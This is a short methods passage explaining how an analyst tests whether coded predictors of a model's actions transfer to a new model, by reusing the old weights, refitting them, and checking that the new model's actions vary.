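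To test whether a result transfers to a new model, the analyst can measure that model's action rates, keep the old weights for the codes, and score the predictions on new rollouts. If the gain disappears, the analyst can refit the weights on some of the new data. If refitting restores the gain, the codes still help predict the action, but their relationship with it has changed. If it doesn't, the checks for a missing gain apply, starting with whether the new model's actions vary at all on these prompts.
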